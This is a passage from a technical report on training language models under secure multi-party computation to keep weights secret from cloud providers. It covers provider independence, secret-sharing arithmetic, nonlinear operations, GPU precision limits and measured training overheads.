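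Spreading the three parties over three regions of the same provider, say Virginia, Ireland and Singapore, is somewhat better. A technician in one building can no longer reach all the machines, so non-collusion rests on the company's internal separation of staff and administrative tools. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) makes a similar case for servers run by different parts of one organisation, arguing that this removes a single point of vulnerability and makes a breach easier to detect, but it describes using different organisations as significantly stronger. Separate regions do not solve the problem for a developer worried about the provider itself, because the same executives are in charge of all of them.

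Three separate providers under one government pass that test. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are competitors, but all three are American companies, and American courts can give orders to each of them. Non-collusion then depends on whether the law lets the government compel the providers to hand over their shares and keep quiet about it. If each party holds two of the three shares, orders to two of them are enough to reconstruct the data.

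A developer in the same country may gain little by guarding against this, because the government could order the developer to hand over the weights. A foreign developer has more reason to worry. It could choose providers in different countries, though communication between them would be slower. Liu and colleagues want the parties' data centres close together for speed, but mention that the centres could be on either side of a national border.

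Suppose three providers in three countries all use the same chips and firmware (the built-in software that controls the chips). Non-collusion then depends on the chip maker's honesty and competence. A hidden flaw in the firmware could give an attacker the same way into all three parties, though the attacker would still have to reach each provider's machines and get the shares out. Liu and colleagues call this "ambient trust" and point out that it exists regardless of where the data centres are.

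A developer could reduce the risk by choosing providers with different chips. Shares consist of whole numbers, so the chips would not round them differently, but the developer would have to write and tune the software for each type, and the slowest would limit the speed of the whole computation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) treats the chip maker and the data centre's operator as separate parties between which a system divides trust. In that design, a hardware flaw exposes the data only if a compromised operator also exploits it, whereas under MPC on identical chips, the flaw could expose every party.

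The last case is a provider that owns part of the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with chips. A shareholder loses money if the developer does badly, so it has less reason than a pure competitor to steal the weights or sabotage the run. But it may not need the other providers' secret shares to get the weights, because the developer has the finished model in readable form, and an owner may get access to it through a licence or through influence over management. MPC does not restrict what the developer does with its output, so secrecy depends on the shareholder's contractual rights and the independence of the developer's management. A majority owner could probably just ask for the weights. Two providers that both hold stakes in the developer might also share an interest in checking on their investment, which would weaken the argument that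 rivals will report each other.

### Splitting up the model is not MPC

A simpler way for a developer to use several providers is to give each one a different piece of the model. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, do this for models that are already trained and call it secure multi-party computation. The client keeps the first and last layers, and servers run the layers in between. When they divided the middle layers of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight language model, between two servers, the client kept about 1.5 billion weights and each server got about 3.3 billion.

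Each server therefore holds about 41% of the model in readable form, along with the intermediate results that pass through its layers. Shrestha and colleagues argue that one honest server is enough to stop the others from reconstructing the whole model. Even if that is right, each server can read its own part without colluding with anyone. In MPC with secret sharing, each party holds a share of every weight but cannot read any of the weights.

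If a model has two weights, 2 and 7, splitting it by layers gives the 2 to one provider and the 7 to the other, while secret sharing gives each provider a random-looking piece of each weight.

Dividing the training data into batches exposes even more of the model. In the usual method, each provider needs the current weights to train on its own batches, so it sees the whole model as well as its part of the data. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems in which small devices hand their training to a more powerful host, describes the same weakness. In one design, each client's data is stored separately to keep other clients out, but the host loads the records and labels in plaintext and also processes the model's state. In another, the device runs the first layers itself, but by default the host still receives the labels and the intermediate results.

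### What deployed systems do

Distributed trust is already widely used for much lighter work than training. Divvi Up, a service that collects statistics about how people use software, splits each measurement into two shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations. The servers add up the shares and reconstruct only the total. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), Divvi Up has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, including some from the Firefox browser.

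Jones and Geoghegan write that the hardest barrier to deployment was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. Through Divvi Up, the non-profit Internet Security Research Group offers this as a service, running one server while the customer runs the other. A non-profit can do this because the system computes only simple statistics, such as sums, counts and histograms, and runs on ordinary cloud machines. The second party in a large training run would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few organisations have.

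Practice varies on how separate the parties have to be. Liu and colleagues report that in industry each party often runs its part on its own infrastructure. When the parties use public clouds, many designers require them to use different ones, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, while others accept different regions of the same cloud. In some industry deployments a single administrator controls all the parties.

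For heavier jobs, including AI training, Liu and colleagues propose that large cloud companies build small data centres within the same city block and connect them directly. Each company would employ its own staff and guard its own building. A fast 150-metre fibre cable costs about $500, so the companies could link the servers one to one. Customers would split their data into shares and give one to each company. A developer would need a similar arrangement, but with data centres big enough for a training run. Liu and colleagues knew of no such deployment in 2025.

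Liu and colleagues also describe a version that does not depend on the cloud companies. The parties would put their own servers in a building run by a colocation company, which supplies power and network connections but does not control the software. The building's owner could still tamper with the hardware, so Liu and colleagues suggest developing cages that wipe a server's memory or cut its power if someone breaks in. But each party has to bring its own servers, so this option does not help a developer that rents chips because it cannot buy enough of them.

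## How a training step is computed on secret shares

Once a developer has found independent parties, it gives them shares of the training data and of the model's starting weights, and they repeat the training step on those shares. Each step for a transformer has the same four stages as for the toy model with one weight: forward pass, loss, backward pass and weight update. In the forward pass, the transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer uses attention to combine information from different tokens and also processes each token separately.

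Adding shares requires no messages, but each multiplication of two secret numbers takes a round of messages, and a single nonlinear operation can take dozens of rounds.

### Fractions as whole numbers

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, but most weights are small fractions. The parties therefore multiply every number by the same constant and round the result, which is called fixed-point encoding. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses the constant 2^16, or 65,536, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. Its modulus is 2^64, which is convenient because a 64-bit processor automatically drops any bits beyond the 64th. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, just as 95 can represent −5 in arithmetic modulo 100.

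Multiplying two numbers in this encoding makes the result too large by a factor of the constant. Suppose the constant is 100, so that 1.5 becomes 150 and 0.04 becomes 4. The product of the encoded numbers is 600, which stands for 6 instead of the correct 0.06. The parties must therefore divide the product by 100, a step called truncation.

The parties can't simply divide their shares. Suppose the modulus is 10,000 and two parties hold 2,300 and 8,300 as shares of 600. If each divides its share by 100, they get 23 and 83, which add up to 106 instead of 6. Pentyala and colleagues fix this with a common trick. The second party subtracts its share from the modulus, divides by 100, and subtracts the result from the modulus, so 8,300 becomes 1,700, then 17, then 9,983. The two results now add up to 10,006, which wraps around to 6.

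The trick fails if the original shares add up to the secret without wrapping. For example, shares of 200 and 400 give 9,906, which stands for a negative number. Failures happen about 6% of the time in this example, but they become rarer as the modulus grows. With Pentyala and colleagues' settings, the probability of failure for a product between −256 and 256 is at most about one in 8 million. But each failure shifts the result by about 4 billion, and training a large language model takes billions of truncations per step, so even rare failures could spoil the training.

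Other methods avoid these failures by doing more work. In *PriFFT*, a system for fine-tuning language models (training a finished model a little further for a particular task), You, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest truncating locally at first, then switching to a more accurate method, which needs extra messages, when the model has nearly stopped improving. In *Adam in Private*, Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues (2021) have the parties compute on shares whether the original shares wrapped, and correct the result without any party learning whether they did.

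### Multiplying two secret numbers

The standard method for two parties, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses three numbers called a Beaver triple. Two of them, a and b, are random, and the third, c, is their product. The parties hold shares of all three but don't know any of them. A dealer can prepare the triples during preprocessing because they don't depend on the data.

To multiply an input x by a weight w, the parties subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, and their shares of b from their shares of w. They then reveal the two differences, d = x − a and e = w − b, to each other. Since x = a + d and w = b + e, the product is

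x × w = (a + d) × (b + e) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

The parties already hold shares of c. They can calculate shares of d × b and e × a without communicating, because each product is a shared number multiplied by a number that both parties know. They both know d and e, so one of them adds d × e to its share.

For example, let x be 7 and w be 5, in arithmetic modulo 100, and let the triple be 3, 4 and 12.

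| | Machine A | Machine B | Total after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of x | 61 | 46 | 7 |
| Shares of w | 28 | 77 | 5 |
| Shares of a | 90 | 13 | 3 |
| Shares of b | 55 | 49 | 4 |
| Shares of c | 37 | 75 | 12 |
| Shares of d = x − a | 71 | 33 | 4 |
| Shares of e = w − b | 73 | 28 | 1 |
| Shares of the product | 51 | 84 | 35 |

The machines reveal only the 4 and the 1. Machine A calculates its share of the product as 37 + 4 × 55 + 1 × 90 + 4 × 1 = 351, which wraps to 51. Machine B does the same calculation with its own shares, but without the last term, and gets 84. The two results add up to 35 after wrapping, which matches the same calculation on the secret numbers, 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

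The machines can reveal that d is 4 without leaking anything about the secret, because a is random and could have any value. But they can use each triple only once. If they masked another secret, 9, with the same a, they would reveal a difference of 6. Anyone who compared the 6 with the 4 would know that the second secret was 2 larger than the first.

The same formula works for whole tables of numbers, as You and colleagues describe. The triple then consists of two random tables and their product. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, but each machine sends only its shares of the two masked tables, or 2 million numbers. The parties can also do fewer truncations, because each entry of the result is a sum of many products and they can truncate the sum instead of every product.

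Pentyala and colleagues avoid most of this communication because the weights in their system are public, so each server can multiply its share of the data directly by the weights. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can't do this. When Pentyala and colleagues kept everything secret, each server had to send 41.5 MB per prediction instead of 0.5 MB, partly because the model also needed many more comparisons.

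### Multiplying with three parties

Tan and colleagues use a three-party scheme that needs no triples. Each party holds two of the three shares of each secret. The product of two secrets is the sum of nine smaller products, one for each combination of shares, and the parties can calculate all nine between them without communicating.

Suppose the shares of 7 are 17, 88 and 2, and the shares of 5 are 60, 9 and 36, again modulo 100.

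| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 it holds | 17, 88 | 88, 2 | 2, 17 |
| Shares of 5 it holds | 60, 9 | 9, 36 | 36, 60 |
| Sum of its three products, after wrapping | 53 | 78 | 4 |
| Blinding number | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| New share of the product | 73 | 23 | 39 |

Party 1, for example, calculates 17 × 60 + 88 × 60 + 17 × 9 = 6,453, which wraps to 53. The three parties' wrapped sums add up to 135, which wraps to 35. Each party now holds one share of the result but needs two for the next multiplication, so it sends its share to a neighbour. The neighbour knows some of the numbers behind this share, so the party first adds a random-looking blinding number to hide the rest. The parties generate the blinding numbers from short shared keys so that they add up to 0 after wrapping and don't change the result.

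To multiply two matrices, each party does three matrix multiplications and sends one 64-bit number for each entry of the result. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, each party sends a million numbers, half as many as with a Beaver triple, and there is no preprocessing. These savings require accepting a lower corruption threshold. Truncation is a separate step that takes two more rounds of messages.

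### Finding the sign of a secret number

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the machines need to compute, in shared form, whether a number is negative. Neither machine can tell from its own share. If machine A holds 61 and machine B holds 44, the secret is 5, but if B holds 34, the secret is 95, which stands for −5. The sign depends on the sum of the two shares, including any carrying from one digit to the next.

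One solution is binary conversion, in which the parties turn their shares into shares of individual bits and add them with a circuit that works like addition on paper. They can add two bits without communicating if they ignore the carry, but to compute the carry they have to multiply secret bits, which requires exchanging messages. For 64-bit numbers, the simplest circuit needs about 64 successive rounds of messages. Faster circuits use fewer rounds but more data.

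Function secret sharing moves most of this work into preprocessing. Suppose a dealer chooses a random mask, 30, and gives the two parties shares of it. The parties add these to their shares of the secret and reveal the total, which is 37 if the secret is 7, and 25 if it is −5. They don't know the mask, so they learn nothing about the secret from the total. The dealer does know the mask, so it can work out in advance which totals mean the secret is negative, namely all except those from 30 to 79. It writes these answers in a table of 100 zeros and ones and gives each party a share of every entry. If the total is 37, each party looks up the entry for 37 in its own table and gets a share of the answer.

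With 64-bit numbers, the table would be far too large to store, so real systems compress each party's table into a key from which the party can calculate any entry. The keys in Pentyala and colleagues' system take up a little over a kilobyte per comparison. Like a triple, a key can be used only once, because reusing the mask would reveal the difference between two secrets.

Pentyala and colleagues' system makes 12,624 comparisons per prediction, so the keys for 100,000 predictions take up more than a terabyte on each server. In return, each server sends 0.5 MB per prediction instead of the 13.2 MB that binary conversion needs. When they processed 512 predictions at a time over a one-gigabit-per-second network, each prediction took 10 milliseconds, compared with 219 milliseconds for binary conversion.

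These times exclude preprocessing. The dealer took 78 seconds to do the preprocessing for 512 predictions, which the servers then computed in about 5 seconds. Huang and colleagues point out that preprocessing can be done during idle periods only if requests arrive slowly enough. A training run has no idle periods, so the dealer would need enough computing power to keep up with the parties for months.

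Once the parties hold shares of a secret number's sign, they compute ReLU by converting the sign into a 1 for positive numbers or a 0 for negative ones and multiplying the secret by it. Pentyala and colleagues' ReLU takes three rounds in total, however many numbers the parties process at once. The larger of two numbers u and v is u + ReLU(v − u), so the parties can also find the maximum of a list by comparing the numbers in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. For a list of 76 numbers, this takes seven stages and 21 rounds.

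### Exponentials, division and square roots

The parties approximate other nonlinear operations with additions and multiplications. For the exponential function, Tan and colleagues approximate e^x as (1 + x/512)^512. Since 512 is 2^9, the parties can calculate this by squaring 1 + x/512 nine times. For x = −1, the result is 0.3675, while the correct value is 0.3679. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the error was never more than 0.0006 when x was zero or negative.

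The parties divide using the Newton-Raphson method, which starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. To find 1/y, they replace their guess z with 2z − yz². If y is 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, quickly approaching 0.25. *Panther* (2025), a four-party system for training and running neural networks on data about networks of connections, uses a similar formula to find 1/√y, replacing the guess z with (z/2) × (3 − yz²).

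A bad first guess makes these methods slow or stops them from working. The parties can't see y, so they need a guess that works for every value y might take. Tan and colleagues divide only by numbers between 1 and 200, start from 1/200 and run 13 iterations. Attrapadung and colleagues instead scale each secret number into a narrow range where the approximation works well, and combine the approximation with tables of precomputed values.

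### The nonlinear parts of a transformer

Nonlinear operations come up throughout a training step.

| Part of the training step | Difficult operations | Method on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up tokens | Picking a secret row of a secret table | Multiplication by a row of zeros with a single one |
| Attention | Softmax: maximum, exponential, division | Comparisons, repeated squaring, Newton-Raphson |
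| Normalisation | Division by a square root | Newton-Raphson |
| Activation function | The sign for ReLU, smooth curves for GELU | Comparisons, or exponentials and division |
| Loss | Softmax over all possible next tokens | The same as for attention |
| Weight update with Adam | A square root and a division for every weight | Newton-Raphson |

The step in the first row is trivial in plaintext but harder on secret shares. A machine normally finds the list of numbers for a token by looking up a row of a table, but the row number would reveal the token. Pentyala and colleagues instead represent each symbol as a list of zeros with a single one at that symbol's position, and multiply it by the table. Their alphabet has only 65 symbols. Language models usually have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so this method would turn each token into a very long list of shares.

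Softmax uses the most resources of any nonlinear operation in attention. For each token, attention scores how relevant every token in the text is to it, and softmax turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1. It calculates the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The parties first subtract the token's largest score from all its scores, which keeps the exponentials between 0 and 1 without changing the result. A text of 512 tokens has about 262,000 scores in each attention calculation, and a text twice as long has four times as many.

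*SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that when all of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, was fine-tuned under MPC, softmax in attention took 75% of the time. The backward pass and weight update together took 73%, which overlaps with the softmax figure because the backward pass also has to deal with softmax. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass in plaintext too, so the 73% is not unusual. Softmax takes an unusually large share under MPC, since most of the work in plaintext is matrix multiplication.

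Normalisation keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which requires a square root. The activation function, which the model applies after some of the multiplications, is often a smooth curve such as GELU, which takes more than the single comparison ReLU needs. The usual loss for language models includes a logarithm, but Tan and colleagues note that the backward pass does not need the logarithm. The gradient at the model's output is the predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. The parties can therefore train the model without calculating the loss, though a developer would probably want to see it occasionally to check that training is going well.

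Division takes more repetitions in a language model than in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The number of repetitions grows with the largest possible divisor, and the last softmax divides by a sum over every possible next token. With 100,000 tokens instead of 200 categories, their formula would need about 22 repetitions instead of 13 for the same accuracy.

The toy model updated each weight by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient. Developers of language models generally use Adam or a variant of it, which adjusts the step for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With 100 billion weights, the parties would have to calculate 100 billion square roots and divisions at every step. They would do this only once per batch, so larger batches reduce this work per token.

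Adam can also make up for some of this extra work by training a network in fewer passes through the data. Attrapadung and colleagues used it to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and reached 95.64% accuracy after one pass. Two earlier systems with a simpler weight update made 15 passes.

### Changing the model to suit the protocol

A developer could also replace the difficult operations with easier ones. *HD-cos Networks* (Jitkrittum, Lukasik and colleagues, 2021) uses the cosine as the activation function because cos(p + q) = cos p × cos q − sin p × sin q. If p and q are the two shares of a secret, each party can calculate the cosine and sine of its own share in the ordinary way. The parties can then combine the results in just two rounds of messages. Squaring would take only one round, but networks that use it as the activation function often perform worse.

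Jitkrittum and colleagues found that their networks were as accurate as ordinary ones with ReLU on several public datasets. Those networks consisted mostly of fully connected layers, so the result may not apply to large transformers. Attrapadung and colleagues warn about substitutions of this kind, citing Keller and Sun's finding that a common replacement for softmax reduced accuracy in training, sometimes significantly.

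*SecP-Tuning* goes further and eliminates the backward pass. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a short list of numbers that it adds to the input. The data owner tries different values for these numbers, using plaintext calculations on its own machine to find the loss for each and choose the next values to try. Together with a form of attention that is faster to compute under MPC, this made fine-tuning about 12 times faster than adjusting all the weights under MPC. The method works because the model has already learned most of what it needs, so it would not help a developer that is training a model from scratch.

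### Why graphics chips are bad at this

Much of the speed of graphics chips in AI comes from special units that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Most of these numbers are in floating-point format, which keeps the leading digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding works for weights, because a small relative error in them rarely matters, but shares must be kept exact.

For example, suppose the modulus is a million and two parties hold 613,482 and 386,560 as shares of 42. If a chip rounds each share to three significant digits, the shares become 613,000 and 387,000. They add up to a million, which wraps to 0, so the secret is lost. The rounding errors are small compared with the shares but larger than the secret.

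Shares need exact arithmetic with 64-bit whole numbers. Pentyala and colleagues note that PyTorch can't multiply matrices of these numbers on NVIDIA's chips. 64-bit floating-point numbers aren't precise enough, because they can't represent every whole number above 2^53. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) also excludes three common low-precision formats from exact calculations, unless the numbers are first split into pieces by a method proven to work.

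Tan and colleagues split each 64-bit number into four 16-bit pieces, as one might split 3,512 into 35 hundreds and 12. To multiply 3,512 by 4,707, one could calculate 35 × 47, 35 × 7, 12 × 47 and 12 × 7, append the right number of zeros to each result, and add them. If the modulus is 10,000, the first product is unnecessary, because 35 hundreds times 47 hundreds is a multiple of 10,000 and wraps to 0.

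The same thing happens with 64-bit numbers. Write the pieces of the two numbers as a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting with the lowest. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ has to be multiplied by 2^(16(i + j)). If i + j is 4 or more, this is a multiple of 2^64 and disappears. Of the 16 possible products, ten are left:

- a₀ with b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃
- a₁ with b₀, b₁ and b₂
- a₂ with b₀ and b₁
- a₃ with b₀

Each product of two pieces is below 2^32, so the chip can add about two million of them in 64-bit floating point before the sum reaches 2^53, where rounding errors begin. Using three larger pieces would mean fewer products, but Tan and colleagues found that the chip could then add too few of them accurately. With 22-bit pieces, a sum of just 256 products could be too large.

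In Tan and colleagues' three-party scheme, each party therefore does 3 × 10 = 30 multiplications on tables of 64-bit floating-point numbers. Plaintext training typically does one multiplication instead, using 16-bit numbers, which AI chips handle much faster. Because a graphics chip can do many of the ten multiplications in parallel, splitting the numbers into pieces made the calculations only about 2 times slower for small inputs, but about 9 times slower for larger ones. The pieces also use memory, which limits batch size.

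Pentyala and colleagues offer an alternative that uses eight 8-bit pieces, because some chips have fast units for 8-bit integers. By the same reasoning, this requires 36 products instead of ten, but each is much faster.

For nonlinear operations, evaluating a key in function secret sharing requires the chip to do 63 encryption steps one after another, and its fast units for multiplying matrices can't help. Pentyala and colleagues wrote software that runs thousands of comparisons side by side, which made their whole system 2.9 to 4.3 times faster. In their largest batches, computation then took 0.9 milliseconds per prediction and communication took 8.6, so a faster chip would have made little difference without a faster network. Huang and colleagues found that processors using binary conversion waste a lot of energy during its frequent exchanges of messages.

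### What happens to accuracy

Fixed-point numbers and approximations introduce errors, but a finished model can tolerate them if the encoding is precise enough. Tan and colleagues compared the outputs of two image recognition models with and without MPC. With 12 to 14 bits for the fraction, the outputs of AlexNet, a fairly shallow network, were off by around 1% on small images. The outputs of ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, were off by almost 5% on larger images, but with 20 bits the error fell below 0.02%. Deeper networks seem to need more precision because each layer adds its own errors to those from earlier layers.

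Training is a harder test because errors can build up over many steps. Tan and colleagues also trained three image models under MPC and in plaintext, using 20 bits and the same starting weights for both.

| Model and data | Accuracy under MPC | Accuracy in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 93.97% | 93.34% |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of small images | 59.60% | 59.77% |
| AlexNet, 200 kinds of images | 17.82% | 17.51% |

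The differences are small and go in both directions, so they look like chance. But the runs were short: Tan and colleagues trained LeNet for five passes through the data and AlexNet, which started from pretrained weights, for only one. The results show no visible harm from the errors over a few thousand steps, but they don't show what would happen over a full training run.

You et al. found that language models were slightly but consistently less accurate when fine-tuned under MPC than in plaintext. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 85.13% after fine-tuning in plaintext, 84.21% under MPC with the more accurate truncation, and 83.72% under MPC with local truncation for part of the work. For the larger BERT-large, the figures were 86.76%, 84.79% and 83.23%. Accuracy also fell in the other tasks and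 models they tried, usually by one to four percentage points.

They used 16 bits for the fraction instead of 20, which may explain part of the difference from Tan et al.'s results. They also trained only the last parts of each model, so errors had less chance to build up than in full training. You et al. argue that training is not very sensitive to small errors, because each update averages over many examples and developers often add random noise on purpose.

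That argument applies to random errors but not to numbers that are too small for the encoding. With 20 bits, the smallest positive number is about 0.00000095. If a weight has a gradient of 0.0005, its square is 0.00000025, which rounds to zero. Adam then divides by the square root of zero. It normally adds a tiny constant to prevent this, but the usual value, 0.00000001, also rounds to zero. The parties could avoid this by first multiplying the gradients by a large number, as developers sometimes do in low-precision plaintext training.

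The parties could also use more bits for the fraction, but only up to a limit, because a product has twice as many fractional bits as each factor until the parties truncate it. With 20 fractional bits, a product uses 40 of the 64 available bits for the fraction, which leaves 24 for the sign, the whole-number part and the safety margin that local truncation needs. With 28 bits, only 8 would be left. A modulus of 2^128 would provide plenty of room, but every message would be twice as long, and each multiplication would take 36 products of 16-bit pieces instead of ten.

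Higher precision also makes nonlinear operations slower. Wang and colleagues compared softmax in their system, SecDVA, and in Shark, another actively secure system. SecDVA took 1.66 times as long as the original Shark but only 19% as long as a version they had rewritten for higher precision. These ratios imply that the rewritten version took almost nine times as long as the original, though some of the slowdown may be due to the rewriting itself.

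## Measured overhead of training under MPC

In the most direct comparison with plaintext training, small image recognition networks trained about 600 to 1,600 times slower under MPC. Researchers have fine-tuned language models with a few hundred million weights under MPC, but nobody seems to have trained a modern language model from scratch this way.

### What an overhead figure has to state

An overhead factor means little unless the reader knows how the researchers obtained both times. They need to state:

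- how long the same job takes in plaintext
- the number and type of machines on each side
- the speed and delay of the network
- the batch size
- whether the time includes preprocessing
- whether they completed the training run or extrapolated from a few steps

Batch size, network speed and whether preprocessing is counted can each change the measured time by a factor of ten or more. Tan and colleagues found that AlexNet under MPC took 0.91 seconds to classify one small picture and 1.09 seconds to classify 64, so the time per picture fell by a factor of 53. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same training step took 60 seconds on a fast local network and 664 seconds on a slower long-distance one. Leaving out the dealer's preprocessing makes Pentyala and colleagues' system look about 16 times faster.

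Papers on MPC rarely agree on these points. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running trained models privately, which form 1,891 possible pairs. In 395 of these pairs, both systems had done the same task. Only one of those pairs also matched in other respects, such as what the systems hide, which adversary they resist and which costs they count. That pair matched because one team had rebuilt the other's system on the same benchmark.

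Das and colleagues also looked at where the advertised speedups came from. Better protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as a lighter model, faster hardware or a different way of counting. The review doesn't cover training, but papers on training differ in the same ways.

### Training from scratch, 2017 to 2021

The early systems are out of date, but they provide the only direct comparison with plaintext among the systems discussed here. Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang's SecureML (2017) let two servers train linear models and small neural networks on secret-shared data. Many later systems, including Xie and colleagues' VeilTune, still use SecureML's trick of having each party truncate its own share.

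In 2020, FALCON used three parties to train larger image recognition networks. It ran on ordinary processors, and the paper argued that private training would need graphics chips to scale much further.

In 2021, Tan and colleagues tested CRYPTGPU on three machines rented from Amazon in the same region, each with one NVIDIA V100 GPU. The network between them carried 1.25 GB per second with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds. The protocol needs no preprocessing, so none is missing from the measured times.

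The main test trained AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 categories. Under MPC, one training step on a batch of 128 pictures took 11.30 seconds and required 6.98 GB of communication. The same step took 0.0099 seconds in plaintext, so MPC took about 1,140 times as long. Other tests timed different networks and datasets.

| Network and data | Pictures per batch | Seconds under MPC | Seconds in plaintext | Overhead factor |
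|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 128 | 2.21 | 0.0025 | 884 |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of small images | 128 | 2.91 | 0.0049 | 594 |
| VGG-16, ten kinds of small images | 32 | 12.14 | 0.0089 | 1,364 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 128 | 11.30 | 0.0099 | 1,141 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 13.89 | 0.0086 | 1,615 |

Tan and colleagues put the gap at roughly 2,000 times, which is higher than any of these ratios but of the same order of magnitude.

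These factors compare MPC on three machines with plaintext training on one. A developer training in plaintext could split each batch across three chips and finish sooner. For a developer that pays for every chip, the overhead is therefore three times these factors. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, MPC used about 3,400 times as much chip time as plaintext training, or 6,000 times using Tan and colleagues' round figure.

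The overhead factor may also be higher for bigger jobs. When Tan and colleagues moved AlexNet from the small images to Tiny ImageNet, where each picture has four times as many pixels, the time almost quadrupled under MPC but only doubled in plaintext. This is probably because small jobs leave a graphics chip partly idle in plaintext, so it can do more work in little extra time. If so, the factor would be higher for jobs that already keep the chip busy in plaintext.

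Tan and colleagues broke the 11.30 seconds down by type of operation. Layers that consist of multiplications and additions took 5.60 seconds, ReLU took 4.16, softmax 1.04 and pooling (which shrinks the picture between layers) 0.37. Even if a better chip ran the multiplication and addition layers instantly, the step would still take 5.7 seconds, about 580 times as long as in plaintext.

On the same task, FALCON ran on three machines with 36 processor cores each and took 415.67 seconds per step, about 37 times as long as CRYPTGPU. Almost all of the difference came from the layers made of multiplications and additions, which took FALCON 402 seconds. FALCON was faster at ReLU, which took it 1.92 seconds. FALCON's total time was 42,000 times the plaintext time, but much of that overhead has nothing to do with cryptography, because FALCON ran on ordinary processors and the plaintext training ran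 on a graphics chip.

Tan and colleagues estimate that a full training run on Tiny ImageNet would take about ten days with CRYPTGPU, 375 days with FALCON and 13 minutes in plaintext. They extrapolated from the time for one step, assuming 100 passes through the data, or about 78,000 steps. The runs they completed lasted only a few thousand steps.

The models were also smaller than the standard versions. AlexNet normally has 61 million weights, but Tan and colleagues shrank its last layers to suit smaller images. They also replaced one type of pooling with another that is easier to compute under MPC. Each party had only one GPU because CRYPTGPU could not split the work across several, and the GPU's 16 GB of memory limited VGG-16 to batches of eight images on Tiny ImageNet.

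### No modern language model from scratch

Research on training from scratch has not moved on to large language models since then. In November 2026, Xie and colleagues named four general systems for private training: SecureML, FALCON, CrypTen (an open-source library that CRYPTGPU extends) and Piranha (a 2022 system for graphics chips). They wrote that these mostly train image classifiers. Ma (2025) likewise found in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* that earlier studies of private training mainly used simple classifiers and shallow neural networks.

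None of these systems, including the newer Panther and SecDVA, has trained a modern language model from scratch, so none provides an overhead factor for doing so.

Ma, Makri and Zisaric (2026) point out in *PriFT* that most researchers have used MPC to run finished models rather than train them, because training takes much more computation. Even in that work, the largest model in Das and colleagues' review had 13 billion weights, while the largest models in commercial use have more than a trillion.

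Researchers who train language models under MPC fine-tune a pretrained model. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than training from scratch, and most of the weights can stay fixed. How long it takes depends heavily on which parts of the model they leave outside MPC.

### Fine-tuning the last layers

PriFFT (You et al.) is designed for a company that wants to fine-tune its language model on its clients' data. The company's server and a client act as the two parties. The server can't see the client's texts, and the client can't see the weights being tuned. But most of the weights stay fixed, and both parties can read those.

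You et al. tuned only the pooler and the classifier, the small final layers that turn the model's output into a prediction. In BERT-base, these have about 600,000 of the 110 million weights. The tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

The baseline for comparison is a second version of the system, built with ABY2, an earlier two-party protocol. The table covers one training step of BERT-base on a batch of 32 texts.

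| Version | Seconds | Data sent and received |
|---|---|---|
| ABY2 | 3.15 | 786 MB |
| PriFFT, more accurate truncation | 1.41 | 192 MB |
| PriFFT, local truncation for part of the work | 0.58 | 39 MB |

PriFFT was therefore 2.2 times faster than ABY2 with the more accurate truncation, and 5.4 times faster if the developer accepts a small loss of accuracy. The PriFFT paper defines time as local computing plus data transfer, so it probably excludes generating the single-use keys that PriFFT relies on. All tests ran on a single computer with one graphics chip and a network speed of 2.5 gigabits per second.

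A step time of about a second is weak evidence of how long it would take to train a whole language model. BERT-large has three times as many weights as BERT-base, but its step took only a third longer, at 1.88 seconds. That makes sense if the time depends almost entirely on the last layers.

PriFFT would also give a developer little protection from a compute provider. After each round, the server combines the clients' gradients and updates the weights, so whoever runs the server can read the model. If the provider ran the server, only the training texts would stay hidden.

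Ma, Makri and Zisaric's similarly named system, PriFT, also keeps the large model out of the private training. A transformer turns each input into a list of features, and a small neural network then learns from these features under MPC. Ma and colleagues found that training was about three times faster if they revealed the correct labels and the model's predictions. This might be acceptable when the labels are harmless, but in a language model each correct label is the next token of the training text, so revealing the labels would reveal the text.

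### Fine-tuning without a backward pass

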